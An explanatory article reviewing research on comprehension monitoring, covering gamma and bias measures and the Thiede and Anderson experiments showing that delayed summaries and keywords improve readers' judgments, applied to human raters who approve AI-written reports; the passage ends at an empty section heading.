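# Delayed summaries and self-explanation as remedies for poor comprehension monitoring

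## What is comprehension monitoring, and how is its accuracy measured?

A rater is a person who scores or checks the output of an AI system. Suppose a rater has just finished a thirty-page report in which an AI system explains why a town's wells are turning salty, and must now approve the report or send it back. That decision depends on whether the report's figures are right and its conclusion follows, but also on whether the rater understood it. A rater who stops understanding the report halfway through can reread it if they notice. If they don't notice, they will decide on some other basis, perhaps the report's clear prose and confident tone.

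Comprehension monitoring is checking one's own understanding, and psychologists call the resulting judgment metacomprehension. Studies since the 1980s, mostly of college students reading textbook-like passages, have repeatedly found that readers are bad at telling which passages they have understood. Their judgments usually improve when they first work with the text, for example by summarizing it from memory after a delay or explaining it to themselves. Raters are an obvious group to try this on. But the experiments measure only how well readers judge their own understanding, and a good sign-off requires more than that, because a rater can understand a report perfectly and still miss that it is wrong.

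### The standard experiment

The design dates to 1985, when Glenberg and Epstein adapted it from research on memory for word pairs. Their participants read 15 one-paragraph texts, rated how well they had understood each one, and then answered one question about each (Wiley, Griffin and Thiede, 2005, *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension*). Later researchers kept this sequence but asked more questions about each text, because a single question is a noisy measure of comprehension.

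Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003), in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, used a procedure typical of the later work. They recruited 66 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago and took seven texts of 1,118 to 1,595 words from encyclopedias, on subjects from stress to naval warfare in the Second World War. In the simplest of the three conditions, students read six texts in a row, with the seventh used for practice. The computer then showed each title in turn, and the students rated how well they had understood that text, from 1 (very poorly) to 7 (very well). After rating all six texts, they answered six test questions on each.

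In *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, Wiley, George and Griffin (2025) gave college students six excerpts from a geoscience textbook and, after each one, asked them to predict how many of five questions they would answer correctly. Because the prediction and the test score use the same units, researchers can subtract the score from the prediction, which they cannot sensibly do with a rating from 1 to 7.

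In both experiments, students judged their own understanding of a text, not whether it was accurate or well argued. The researchers compared these judgments with the results.

### Three levels of memory for a text

The tests need a definition of understanding, and most researchers in this field take theirs from the psychologist Walter Kintsch. *Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) distinguishes three levels at which readers remember a text. The surface level holds the exact words and phrases. The textbase holds what the sentences state, whatever their wording. The situation model represents the situation the text describes, connected to what the reader already knew.

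Recognition tests, in which readers say whether they have seen a sentence before, can distinguish the levels. A sentence copied from the text matches the reader's memory at all three levels. A paraphrase matches the textbase and the situation model but not the surface wording. A sentence that expresses something the text only implies matches just the situation model. Researchers can estimate the strength of memory at each level by comparing how often readers accept each kind of sentence.

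Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the difference with two sentences about the heart. The sentences state that blood can flow from the atria down into the ventricles because the walls between them have openings, and that these openings are valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. A reader with only a sound textbase could recite this and say that the passage was about valves. To go further, the reader has to recall how the heart's chambers are arranged and fit the valves into that layout. Without that step, they could not work out, for instance, where the blood would go if a valve failed to close.

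One of the texts that Thiede and his co-authors used, an encyclopedia entry on Norse settlements in the North Atlantic, illustrates the difference between detail and inference questions. A detail question asks which place Norse colonists settled first: Greenland, Iceland, the Shetlands or Vinland. The entry gives the dates in a single paragraph (the Shetlands around 800, Iceland around 874, Greenland around 985, Vinland around 1000), so a reader who remembers that paragraph can answer from the textbase. An inference question asks which modern group most resembles the chieftainships of the Viking period: urban gangs, Midwest farmers, state legislators or college students. The answer is urban gangs, which the entry never mentions. It describes local chieftains who protected their clients, pressed for every advantage over rivals and fought blood feuds in a land without anything like a state.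 To answer, the reader must have combined those facts into an understanding of how such a society worked.

Good inference questions are hard to write. Wiley and colleagues (2005) point out that a question about something the text states directly measures the textbase, while a question that no combination of the text's ideas will answer measures prior knowledge. The gang question leans a little toward prior knowledge, since it takes some idea of how gangs operate. A question from the geoscience experiment depends less on it. Students read about El Niño and were then asked which weather would be best for anchovies off Peru and Ecuador. The excerpt does not mention anchovies, but it covers upwelling, water temperature, air pressure and rain in separate places, and the question states that anchovies are cold-water fish. Before the experiment, five people answered the full set of geoscience questions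 with the excerpts in front of them and got 92 percent right, so most of the questions could be answered with the excerpts at hand.

The situation model is the level of comprehension that matters most for a rater. Someone who can repeat the statements in the report on the salty wells, but can't explain what would happen to the wells in a dry year, is poorly placed to judge the report's conclusion.

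### Relative accuracy

Relative accuracy is how well a reader's judgments rank texts by how well that reader understood them. Researchers express it as a correlation between ratings and test scores, calculated separately for each reader across the set of texts. The most common choice is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which works on pairs of texts. Take a reader who produces these results:

| Text | Rating | Test score |
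|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 1 |

Six texts make 15 pairs. A pair is concordant if the text with the higher rating also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. Text A has both the top rating and the top score, so all five of its pairs are concordant. Text D causes the trouble: the reader rated it below B and below E, then scored higher on it than on either. Those two pairs are discordant. B and C share a rating, and C and D share a score, so gamma leaves both of those pairs out. That makes 11 concordant pairs (C) and 2 discordant pairs (D), and

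gamma = (C − D)/(C + D) = (11 − 2)/(11 + 2) = .69.

A gamma of 1 means the reader ordered every untied pair correctly, 0 means they did no better than chance, and −1 means they got every untied pair backwards. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, give a conversion that makes intermediate values easier to interpret. If V is the share of untied pairs in the right order, gamma equals 2V − 1. Here V is 11/13, or about 85 percent.

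With so few pairs, a single pair can change gamma a lot. If this reader had ranked one more pair in the wrong order, gamma would have been .54. Researchers therefore put little weight on a single reader's value and average across a group.

Ties cause a subtler problem. Higham and Higham use invented data for one person who predicts their memory for 50 word pairs. Gamma is .904 when the predictions are sorted into ten bands, .915 with five bands and .932 with two, although the predictions and the memory test are the same throughout. Coarser bands create more ties, and gamma rises because it discards them. Higham and Higham recommend a calculation from signal detection theory that doesn't count pairs, but most of the research on reading uses the original formula or a Pearson correlation (.72 for the reader above).

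This matters for sign-offs because they have only two bands, approval and rejection. If the reader in the table had approved every text they rated 5 or higher, 8 untied pairs would remain, 7 of them concordant, and gamma would rise to .75 with no change in what the reader knew. A gamma from approvals should therefore not be compared with one from a seven-point scale. A rater who approves everything has no gamma, since every pair is tied. The geoscience experiment lost 32 of its 220 students to identical ratings and missing data.

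### Bias

Gamma depends only on order, so it cannot detect overconfidence. Suppose that each test in the table had seven questions, and that the ratings were predictions of how many the reader would get right. The reader predicted 25 correct answers in all and gave 19, an average of one too many per text. If every prediction were one higher (7, 6, 6, 4, 5 and 3), each pair of texts would keep its order and gamma would stay at .69, but the reader would now be predicting an average of two too many per text.

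That average gap, the amount by which a reader's judgments lie above or below actual performance, is called bias. In this example it rose from +1 to +2. Lowering the original predictions by one instead would reduce bias to zero, but the reader would still rank D on the wrong side of B and E. A reader can therefore have no bias and still rank texts imperfectly, or rank them perfectly while overrating every one.

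Readers tend to overestimate how well they will do on a test. In the geoscience experiment, students who saw no illustrations and drew no sketches predicted that they would answer 54 percent of the questions correctly but answered 41 percent correctly. Wiley and colleagues found overconfidence across all conditions combined. They also found that students who sketched while reading had better relative accuracy but about the same bias as the other students, so an exercise can improve one measure without changing the other.

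To the extent that sign-offs depend on a feeling of having understood, bias and poor ranking cause different problems. A rater with a strong upward bias approves too much, but an employer who knew the size of the bias could correct for it by requiring a higher score for approval. A higher threshold doesn't help when a rater ranks outputs badly, because the wrong outputs get the highest scores. Higham and Higham describe a similar case, a multiple-choice exam that penalizes wrong answers but not blanks. Two students who know the same amount can get different marks because one is better at telling which of their answers are right and leaves the others blank.

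### How well unaided readers do

Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, pooled 145 groups of readers from 94 studies and found an average relative accuracy of .24, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .21 to .26. If this average is interpreted as a gamma, readers put about 62 percent of untied pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Prinz said in an interview with Hoffmann (2021), in *Self-regulated learning*, that the readers ranged from elementary school children to seventy-year-olds. University students were more accurate than schoolchildren, but accuracy was poor for both stories and explanatory texts.

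People judge their learning of simpler material far more accurately. In one study of word pairs that Wiley and colleagues cite in their 2005 article, the correlation between predicted and actual memory reached .93, compared with an average of .27 across 25 studies of reading from the psychologist Ruth Maki's laboratory. Wiley and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from the tests. If a text leads readers to judge how well they understand its argument, but the test covers isolated facts, their predictions will look poor even if they judged their understanding correctly. Dunlosky and Lipko, in *Metacomprehension* (2007), likewise argue that the usual method may itself lower measured accuracy. The .24 figure therefore applies to this procedure and may understate how well readers can judge their own comprehension.

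For raters, though, the figure could easily be too high. Most of the experiments use texts on unrelated subjects, which are easy to keep apart. Wiley and colleagues (2025) review studies in which correlations approach zero when the texts come from one textbook or are sections of one longer passage. Raters also work with related texts when they judge which sections of a long report they followed, or compare several answers to the same question.

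### Cues

Readers cannot directly observe their own situation model. They infer how well they have understood a text from cues, which are anything they take as a sign of understanding, such as how easily the text read, how familiar the subject was, or how much they can recall. Some cues have almost nothing to do with comprehension. Prinz told Hoffmann that readers should guard against assuming that short texts are easier to understand, and that people in a good mood tend to overestimate themselves.

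Other cues predict performance well on one kind of test but poorly on another. A reader who can recall that Norse colonists reached Iceland around 874 has good reason to expect success on the detail question about settlement dates, but only weak evidence that they could say what Viking chieftains have in common with urban gangs. Judgments are inaccurate when the cue reflects the textbase and the test draws on the situation model.

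After the last test in the geoscience experiment, Wiley and colleagues asked students what they had based their predictions on. About 45 percent mentioned factors such as interest, familiarity, text length or how much they remembered. The rest mentioned signs of comprehension, such as whether they could explain the topic or connect its ideas. Relative accuracy averaged .11 in the first group and .25 in the second. But the students chose their own cues, so the second group may have been more skilled readers to begin with.

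## Do keywords and summaries written after a delay improve readers' judgments?

In the standard experiment, students finish reading and then rate how well they understood each text, based on their impression of it. Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson, educational psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested whether students would judge their understanding more accurately if they first had to produce something from memory. In this method, called delayed generation, readers write keywords or a summary, or complete a diagram, some time after reading. In their experiments with college students, delayed generation raised relative accuracy from between .2 and .3 to about .6. Most earlier attempts to improve these judgments had achieved little.

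### Summaries

In *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, Thiede and Anderson (2003) ran two experiments with the same three conditions. Some students summarized each text immediately after reading it. Others read all the texts before summarizing any of them, which created the delay. A control group wrote no summaries. Everyone then rated their comprehension of each text and took a test on it.

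*To What Extent Do Situation-Model-Approach Interventions Improve Relative Metacomprehension Accuracy?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020), a meta-analysis of methods for improving these judgments, lists the results. In the first experiment, with 24 students per group, the average gamma was .60 after delayed summaries and .28 without summaries. In the second, with 30 per group, the averages were .55 and .23. Students who wrote delayed summaries therefore ordered nearly 80 percent of untied pairs of texts correctly, compared with a little over 60 percent for the control group.

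Students who summarized immediately were far less accurate at judging their comprehension than those who waited. Both groups summarized the same texts, so extra work with a text cannot by itself explain the difference. The usual explanation is that memory for a text's wording and details fades faster than the situation model, so a delayed summary is a better test of understanding.

Groups of 24 are small for a measure as noisy as gamma. Prinz and colleagues estimated the benefit in the first experiment at 0.59 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 1.16). On its own, that result is compatible with almost no benefit or a very large one. The second experiment produced a similar estimate of 0.67 (0.15 to 1.18), which makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance.

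### The keyword experiment

Better judgments help little if readers don't act on them, and psychologists at the time disagreed about whether accurate monitoring helped people learn. In a 1992 study of memory, Begg, Martin and Needham found higher test scores in a group that judged its learning less accurately. Thiede and colleagues pointed out that this study gave people the same time for every item, so they couldn't spend more time on the items they knew they hadn't learned.

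The researchers started from a common model of studying, in which learners set a target, compare it with how much they think they have learned, and continue until they see no gap. Learners who misjudge the gap will stop too early on some texts and waste time on others. To test this, the researchers needed to let everyone choose what to reread and to compare groups whose judgments differed in accuracy. They used keywords to create that difference.

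They randomly assigned their 66 students to three groups: delayed keywords, immediate keywords and no keywords. The instructions were to write five keywords that captured the essence of a text, such as "iceberg," "shipwreck" and "tragedy" for a text on the Titanic. The students received no other training in choosing keywords.

In the delayed group, students read all six encyclopedia texts. The computer then showed one title at a time, and the student wrote five keywords for it. Between reading a text and writing its keywords, students always did five other tasks, either reading other texts or writing keywords for them. A student who had followed the entry on Norse settlements might have written "chieftains," "ships," "islands," "farmland" and "decline," while one who had not might have got stuck after "Vikings" and "Greenland," which would be a useful sign that they hadn't understood the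 text.

Students in the immediate group wrote their five keywords as soon as they finished each text. All three groups rated their comprehension only after reading all six texts, so the delayed group had no advantage from rating later. All students then answered six questions on each text, three on details and three requiring inferences.

Students saw how many questions they had answered correctly in total, but not their scores for individual texts, so they still had to judge for themselves which texts they had done badly on. They then saw a list of the six titles and could choose any number to reread, including none. Finally, they took a second test with twelve questions per text, six of them new.

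Delayed keywords produced clearly more accurate ratings than immediate keywords or none. Thiede and colleagues published the average gammas only as a bar chart, and later papers give different numbers. The meta-analysis by Prinz and colleagues lists .58 with delayed keywords and .28 with none. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* gives about .70 for adults with delayed keywords and .27 without a prompt, and *Monitoring and regulation of learning in medical education* gives .71 and .25 for keyword studies. The choice of questions may explain part of the discrepancy. The meta-analysis included only tests of inference or application, so its values for this experiment probably leave out the detail questions. By all of these figures, delayed keywords at least doubled gamma.

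### Passing and returning texts

The choice of what to reread resembles a sign-off. Students who left a text off their list had in effect passed it, and students who selected a text had returned it for more work. These are the average percentages of correct answers for passed and returned texts, before and after rereading:

| Group | Passed texts, first test | Returned texts, first test | Passed texts, second test | Returned texts, second test |
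|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed keywords | 78 | 27 | 67 | 71 |
| Immediate keywords | 49 | 43 | 46 | 51 |
| No keywords | 55 | 44 | 60 | 57 |

Students who wrote keywords after a delay had answered 78 percent of the first-test questions correctly on texts they later chose not to reread, and 27 percent on texts they chose to reread. The gap was only 11 points for students who wrote no keywords and 6 points for those who wrote them immediately. Students in these two groups chose not to reread texts on which they had answered about half the questions incorrectly.

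The groups did not differ reliably in how many of the six texts they returned. The average was 2.6 with delayed keywords, 2.3 with immediate keywords and 2.9 with no keywords. Together with the scores in the table, these averages give a rough idea of how well each group chose. Students who wrote delayed keywords returned 43 percent of their texts, which accounted for about 72 percent of their wrong answers. Students who wrote no keywords returned 48 percent of their texts, which accounted for about 53 percent of their wrong answers. Students who wrote immediate keywords returned 38 percent of their texts, which accounted for about 40 percent of their wrong answers, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random.

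Accurate ratings are only part of the explanation, because students also had to act on them. Thiede and colleagues measured this with a second gamma, between students' ratings and their choices of which texts to reread. A gamma of −1 would mean that a student always chose lower-rated texts over higher-rated ones. The average was −.79 with delayed keywords, −.35 with immediate keywords and −.36 with none. Greater accuracy does not by itself produce this difference, since a student can act on an inaccurate rating as consistently as on an accurate one. Perhaps students who had just struggled to find five keywords for a text took their own low rating more seriously. A rater could similarly misjudge what they understood, or approve an output they knew they hadn't followed.

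### The second test

The three groups scored about the same on the first test, so writing keywords had not taught the students much. On the second test, students who had written keywords after a delay answered 69 percent of the repeated questions correctly, compared with 53 percent for those who wrote them immediately and 56 percent for those who wrote none. On new questions the scores were 66, 51 and 55 percent, so remembering the earlier questions cannot explain the delayed group's higher scores.

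Nearly all of the delayed group's improvement came from the returned texts, which rose from 27 to 71 percent. Their passed texts fell from 78 to 67 percent but still scored higher than passed texts in the other groups. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a text that scores very low on six questions tends to score higher on another test even if nobody rereads it, and one that scores very high tends to drop. But chance alone would raise the returned texts' scores and lower the passed texts' scores, leaving the average across all six texts about the same, and the delayed group's average rose substantially. The immediate group showed no reliable improvement, and the group without keywords showed only a marginal one.

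The delayed group had more to gain from rereading because they chose texts they had largely failed to understand. Why they then scored higher on these texts than other students did on the ones they reread is harder to explain. The no-keyword group's scores on the texts they reread rose from 44 to 57 percent, while the delayed group's reached 71 percent. After failing to come up with keywords, students in the delayed group may have known what to look for the second time, or they may have read more carefully. Thiede and colleagues attribute the higher scores to better monitoring and the better choices that followed from it, but the writing task could also have changed how students reread. They could have separated the two explanations by choosing texts at random for some students to reread.

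The evidence that delayed keywords improve readers' judgments is stronger than the evidence that better judgments improve learning. In a later experiment with 213 undergraduates, *Effects of keyword tasks and biasing titles on metacognitive monitoring and recall*, students who wrote keywords after a delay overestimated their learning less than students who wrote them immediately, but they did not show the further benefit that the researchers had expected.

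The comparison with a sign-off is also limited because students were judging their own understanding of a text, not its quality. If the entry on Norse settlements had misprinted the date for Iceland as 774 instead of 874, a student who concluded that the Norse reached Iceland before the Shetlands would still have been right to say they understood the text, as long as the answer key came from the same entry. But a rater who approved an AI system's report with the same mistake would be wrong. The keyword experiment offers raters help with an earlier decision, whether they have understood a report well enough to judge it or need to read it again.

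### The same readers with and without summaries

The 2003 experiments compared different groups of students, who might have differed in reading skill or in how they used the rating scale. Later experiments avoided this problem by testing every student in every condition. Anderson and Thiede (2008), in *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, did this with 87 college students and again found that accuracy improved only when students summarized after a delay. Prinz and colleagues, who list 75 students for this experiment, give an average gamma of .64 with delayed summaries and .20 without. They estimate the benefit at 0.72 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.97, which is much more precise than the estimate from either 2003 summary experiment.

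In *Poor Metacomprehension Accuracy as a Result of Inappropriate Cue Use*, Thiede, Griffin and colleagues (2010) extended the test to weaker readers. Of the 106 students with complete data in their first experiment, 74 came from an introductory psychology course. The other 32 came from a remedial reading course, which their university required because they had scored below 18 on the ACT, an American college admissions test scored out of 36. The remedial students averaged 14.2 on the ACT, compared with 23.2 for the psychology students.

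Each student attended three sessions, about five days apart, and read five texts of 600 to 800 words in each. In one session they wrote no summaries, in another they summarized each text immediately after reading it, and in a third they wrote their summaries after reading all five. The researchers varied the order of the sessions between students and found that it made no difference. The tests were also longer than in the keyword experiment, with ten questions per text, which all required students to draw an inference or apply what they had read.

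The average gamma rose from .21 without summaries to .63 with delayed ones among the psychology students, and from .08, barely better than guessing, to .48 among the remedial students. The two groups gained almost the same amount, so the remedial students remained behind. But with delayed summaries, they ranked their texts considerably more accurately than the psychology students did without summaries. Immediate summaries did not reliably improve accuracy over writing nothing.

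These averages exclude 36 of the 142 students who began the experiment. Fifteen missed a session, and the researchers dropped the other 21 because they had not answered questions about how they made their judgments or had given every text in a set the same rating. Students who cannot tell which texts they understood better may be especially likely to rate them all the same. Thiede and Anderson co-wrote all four of these papers, so the results still need replication by other teams, even though they are consistent.

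Summarizing did not help the students understand the texts. The psychology students answered about 65 percent of the questions correctly without summaries, 63 percent after delayed summaries, and 58 percent after immediate ones. The remedial students scored about 42 percent in every condition, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

On the seven-point scale, the psychology students' typical rating fell from 4.7 without summaries to 4.4 with delayed ones, and the remedial students' fell from 4.3 to 3.9. A rater who approved every output above a fixed level of confidence would approve fewer after such a drop. But the remedial students' ratings fell furthest, to 3.7, after immediate summaries, which did not reliably improve accuracy. So if approvals fell after an employer introduced a summary step, that would not show that raters had become better at recognizing what they understood.

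## Why does the delay matter?

Thiede, Griffin, Wiley and their co-authors argue that delayed summaries have an advantage because a text's wording and individual statements fade from memory faster than the situation model does.

Right after reading, a student can write a passable summary by repeating sentences they still remember, even if they didn't understand how those sentences fit together. The ease of writing it is therefore poor evidence of understanding. After a delay, the student has forgotten most of the sentences and has to rebuild the content from their situation model, so they get stuck if that model is poor. Answering inference questions depends on the same model, so students tend to do badly later on the texts they struggled to summarize.

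One text that Thiede and colleagues used in their 2010 experiment on summaries argues that schools help keep disadvantaged children disadvantaged, because demanding work develops pupils' thinking but teachers demand less of pupils from a lower social class than their own. The class gap is usually widest for the most disadvantaged children. Just after reading this, a student can write that demanding work is good for pupils and that teachers treat social classes differently, without having connected the two points. Four texts later, that student may remember only that the text was about schools and class. A student who made the connection can still reconstruct the argument, and could also work out what might change if a school hired teachers from its pupils' own background, which the text does not discuss.

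On this account, readers can keep judging their comprehension by how well they remember a text, because the delay makes memory a better sign of comprehension. Thiede and colleagues point out that success in recalling keywords can reflect different levels of memory, depending on how long ago the student read the text.

The claim about forgetting comes from recognition experiments such as the one by Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues. However, exact wording may fade too early to explain much of the delay's effect. In an experiment described in *Video, text, and memory*, researchers tested people's memory for texts immediately, after one day and after seven days. Memory for exact wording fell only slightly over the week, on a measure that separates real memory from a general readiness to answer yes. The researchers attributed this partly to how poor such memory is soon after reading. If readers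 have lost most of the wording by the time they finish a text, they must write an immediate summary mainly from the textbase, their memory for what the sentences stated, and it is mainly this memory that has to fade during the delay.

### Which delay counts

Postponing the keywords changes more than the time since reading. Suppose students read six texts, write keywords for each, and rate all six at the end. For the first text, the two schedules compare like this:

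| Interval | Immediate keywords | Delayed keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Between reading the text and writing its keywords | no other tasks | 5 other tasks |
| Between writing its keywords and rating it | 10 other tasks | 5 other tasks |
| Between writing its keywords and writing the next set | 1 other task | no other tasks |

Any of these differences could have produced the results of the early experiments. By the time students in the immediate group rate the first text, they may have forgotten how hard it was to find keywords for it. Students in the delayed group write the keywords for all the texts in a row, which might make it easier to notice that keywords were harder to find for one text than for another.

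Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues (2005) tried to separate these intervals in the first two of the four experiments in *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*. They found that only the interval between reading and writing keywords mattered. The delayed group's advantage did not come from rating the texts sooner after writing the keywords, or from writing the keywords in one run.

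The delay needs to come between reading and summarizing, and it is easy to misplace. A rater might, for example, summarize an AI system's report right after reading it, then wait until the next morning to score it.

### What readers have to do after the delay

The other two experiments in the 2005 paper tested whether any task done after a delay would work. Students had to produce something themselves to become more accurate; just thinking about a text or reading keywords that someone else had supplied did not help.

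The situation-model explanation fits the finding that supplied keywords didn't help. Someone who reads "chieftains" and "decline" in a list may find both words familiar, but doesn't learn whether they could have come up with them. It is more puzzling that thinking about the text didn't help, since a student could do that by trying to recall its argument. Perhaps most students did something easier. A student who sees the title of the entry on Norse settlements can think "the one about the Vikings" and stop there, but a student who has to fill five blanks must recall more of the text.

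Delaying the rating alone doesn't reliably help either. The standard experiment already includes such a delay, and students' judgments are still poor. In a second experiment in the 2010 paper, Thiede and colleagues gave 21 students from a remedial reading course texts of 250 to 350 words. The students rated each text right after reading it in one session, and rated all five at the end in another. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the sessions, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay because students also took each test earlier in the session with immediate ratings. Wiley and colleagues describe mixed results from older studies, including one in which delayed ratings were more accurate than immediate ones and another in which they were less accurate.

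This is a surprising contrast with memory for word pairs, where delaying the judgment had produced the largest improvement in accuracy that Wiley and colleagues knew of. According to *A Bayesian Inference Model for Metamemory*, the psychologists Spellman and Bjork proposed that people who judge a word pair after a delay first try to retrieve it from long-term memory, then base their judgment on whether they succeed. Someone who has studied the pair "ocean–tree" and now sees "ocean" has one word to look for, which either comes to mind or doesn't. A reader who sees the title of a thousand-word text has no such specific item to retrieve. Writing keywords or a summary may prompt readers to attempt the retrieval that people attempt unprompted for a word pair.

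Hausman and Kubik (2023), in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, tried to encourage retrieval without writing. Their 210 participants studied five passages. Some rated their learning of each passage after a delay, without the passage in front of them, and some were told to retrieve the passages silently. Making the ratings did not improve comprehension a week later, with or without those instructions. Hausman and Kubik suggest that readers may have quickly checked whether a passage felt familiar instead of trying to retrieve it. The experiment is only indirect evidence here because it measured learning, not the accuracy of the ratings. But the same quick check would explain why thinking about a text did so little in the 2005 experiments.

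Many AI outputs come with a summary. Reading it before approving the output is more like reading supplied keywords than writing them.

### Does the amount that comes to mind explain the effect?

According to the accessibility hypothesis, readers judge how well they understood a text by how much of it comes to mind, whether that is the main argument or a minor date. This could explain the effect of the delay without situation models. Immediately after reading, students can recall plenty about almost every text, so the amount hardly differs between texts. Later, they recall much more from some texts than from others. If people remember more of what they understood, the amount they recall after a delay will be a reasonable guide to their test scores.

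Anderson and Thiede used the students' summaries from their 2008 experiment to compare this hypothesis with the situation-model explanation. They examined whether the students' ratings depended more on the details they could reproduce or on the gist, meaning the text's main ideas. Students based their ratings more on details when they had written their summaries immediately, and more on gist when they had written them after a delay.

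That result favors the situation-model explanation, because readers who judged their comprehension only by how much they recalled would have no obvious reason to switch from details to gist. But it is not conclusive, because students forget details during a delay. If their later summaries contained few details, their ratings could hardly have depended on them. Gist is also not quite the same as a situation model, since many texts state their main idea in a sentence, and a student can remember that sentence without understanding why it is true.

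### Does the summary work because it resembles the test?

Thiede and Anderson originally explained their results differently. Students who write a summary immediately can use what is still in short-term memory, but after a delay they have to use long-term memory, as they will in the test. A delayed summary is therefore a more realistic rehearsal for the test.

Research on word pairs offers some support for this idea. Thiede and Dunlosky's *Delaying Students' Metacognitive Monitoring Improves Their Accuracy in Predicting Their Recognition Performance* reports four experiments in which students judged their learning either immediately or a little later. Delayed judgments were more accurate, but students predicted whether they would recognize a pair less accurately than whether they would recall it. This difference fits the idea that people judge a pair by trying to recall it, since that attempt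 resembles a recall test more than a recognition test.

In their 2010 paper, Thiede and colleagues argue against the idea that delayed summaries work by resembling the test. They point out that students who explain a text to themselves while reading also judge their understanding of it more accurately, although they have no delay and are not rehearsing a test from long-term memory. Readers can therefore reach good accuracy in another way, but delayed summaries could still work by resembling the test, because two exercises can improve the same judgments for different reasons.

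The format of the tests is a better objection. Students in these experiments wrote a summary in their own words and then answered multiple-choice questions. These tasks look quite different, yet the students still ranked the texts well, so any useful resemblance must lie in the memory that both tasks draw on. But if long-term memory for a text is mostly the situation model after the delay, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

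A test with detail questions could distinguish between the two explanations. If the delay helps because students retrieve from long-term memory, a delayed summary should help them predict their scores on detail questions as well as on inference questions. If it helps because of the situation model, the benefit should be largely confined to inference questions. The 2010 experiment could not settle this because it had no detail questions, and the 2003 keyword experiment had only three per text, very few for a separate correlation.

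### What students said they relied on

The 2010 experiment also asked students directly what they had based their ratings on. They answered in their own words after rating the five texts in a session and before taking the tests. The researchers sorted the answers into five types. These are the percentages of psychology students who mentioned each type. Students could mention more than one:

| Basis for the rating | No summaries | Immediate summaries | Delayed summaries |
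|---|---|---|---|
| How well they could recall or restate the text | 47 | 51 | 70 |
| Interest in the topic | 43 | 47 | 26 |
| Prior knowledge of the topic | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| Features of the text, such as length or difficulty | 21 | 24 | 16 |
| Whether they could explain its meaning | 6 | 10 | 14 |

After delayed summaries, the psychology students relied more on memory and less on interest, so part of their improvement may have come from using better cues. The remedial students reported much the same cues in every session. About half mentioned memory after delayed summaries, compared with 42 percent when they wrote no summaries, and the share who mentioned features of the text rose from 33 to 42 percent. Yet their accuracy improved about as much as the psychology students' did. A change in reported cues can't explain that improvement, but the same cues may have become more informative.

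The most direct evidence for this comes from 30 students whom Thiede and colleagues classed, based on the students' own reports, as relying on memory after both immediate and delayed summaries. Their average gamma was .25 after immediate summaries and .67 after delayed ones, which means they ordered about 63 percent and 84 percent of untied pairs correctly.

This strongly supports the idea that a delay makes recall a better guide to comprehension, but it doesn't show why. A student who says "I based my rating on how well I could remember the ideas" might have been judging the quality of their situation model or just how much came to mind. They might also have been rehearsing for the test without knowing it. The 30 students would improve under all three explanations.

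Students who judged a text by whether they could explain it were the most accurate, but there were very few of them. In the session without summaries, students who mentioned only this cue had an average gamma of .71, compared with .20 for those who mentioned only memory and −.03 for those who mentioned only features of the text. The .71 comes from at most four students, since only four mentioned explaining at all in that session. Thiede and colleagues also looked at these averages before deciding how to classify students who mentioned several cues. They put anyone who mentioned a feature of the text into the group that relied on such features, partly because most of these students had been inaccurate. The differences between groups in that session are therefore less independent of accuracy than they look. They then used the same classification for the other two sessions, where students who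 relied on explaining were again the most accurate.

At the end of the sessions with summaries, students also answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had thought about their summaries when rating the texts. After delayed summaries, 78 percent of the psychology students and 44 percent of the remedial students said yes. Accuracy was much higher among those who did:

| Average gamma after delayed summaries | Thought about the summary | Did not |
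|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | .73 | .37 |
| Remedial students | .70 | .44 |

Students who thought about their immediate summaries were not reliably more accurate than those who didn't. The situation-model explanation predicts this, because an immediate summary is a poor cue even for someone who pays attention to it. Remedial students who used their delayed summaries were about as accurate as psychology students who used theirs, so the remedial students' lower average may partly reflect not using the summaries, and not just weaker reading. An employer who adds a summary step might want to ask raters to think back to the summary before they score.

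People are often unaware of what they base their judgments on, and these students answered the yes-or-no question only after taking the tests and seeing their total score. Some who said no may have relied on their summaries without noticing. Thiede and colleagues reply that the reports were related to accuracy, which random reports would not have been. That is reasonable evidence that the reports are informative, but students who thought about their summaries may also have been more careful in other ways.

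### How long a delay, and compared with what?

In the summary experiments, students spent the delay reading or summarizing other texts. They may have forgotten the statements in the first text because time had passed or because the later texts had interfered with their memory. A rater who takes a ten-minute break after reading one long report has no later texts to cause interference, and it is an open question whether the passage of time is enough. The break probably does little good if the rater then writes the summary with the report still open, because they can copy its wording.

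The number of texts matters in another way. Egan (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Metacomprehension Calibration Accuracy*, used two texts, one about nuclear dumping in a Russian lake and one about windblown transportation. Egan measured the gap between judgment and test score for each text separately, rather than whether readers ranked the texts correctly. Delayed summaries did not reduce the gap for either text.

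This result is compatible with better ranking. A student who found one summary harder to write than another has good reason to rate their understanding of the first text lower, but can't tell from the difficulty alone whether to expect 40 or 60 percent on the test. A rater who has only one report to sign off has no second summary for comparison.

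## Does explaining a text to oneself improve judgments?

Delayed summaries are inconvenient because the reader has to finish a text, do something else for a while and then come back to it. Self-explanation avoids the wait, because readers explain each part of a text to themselves while reading it. In one experiment it raised relative accuracy to .63, about as high as delayed summaries do, but in another it didn't help.

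### The instructions

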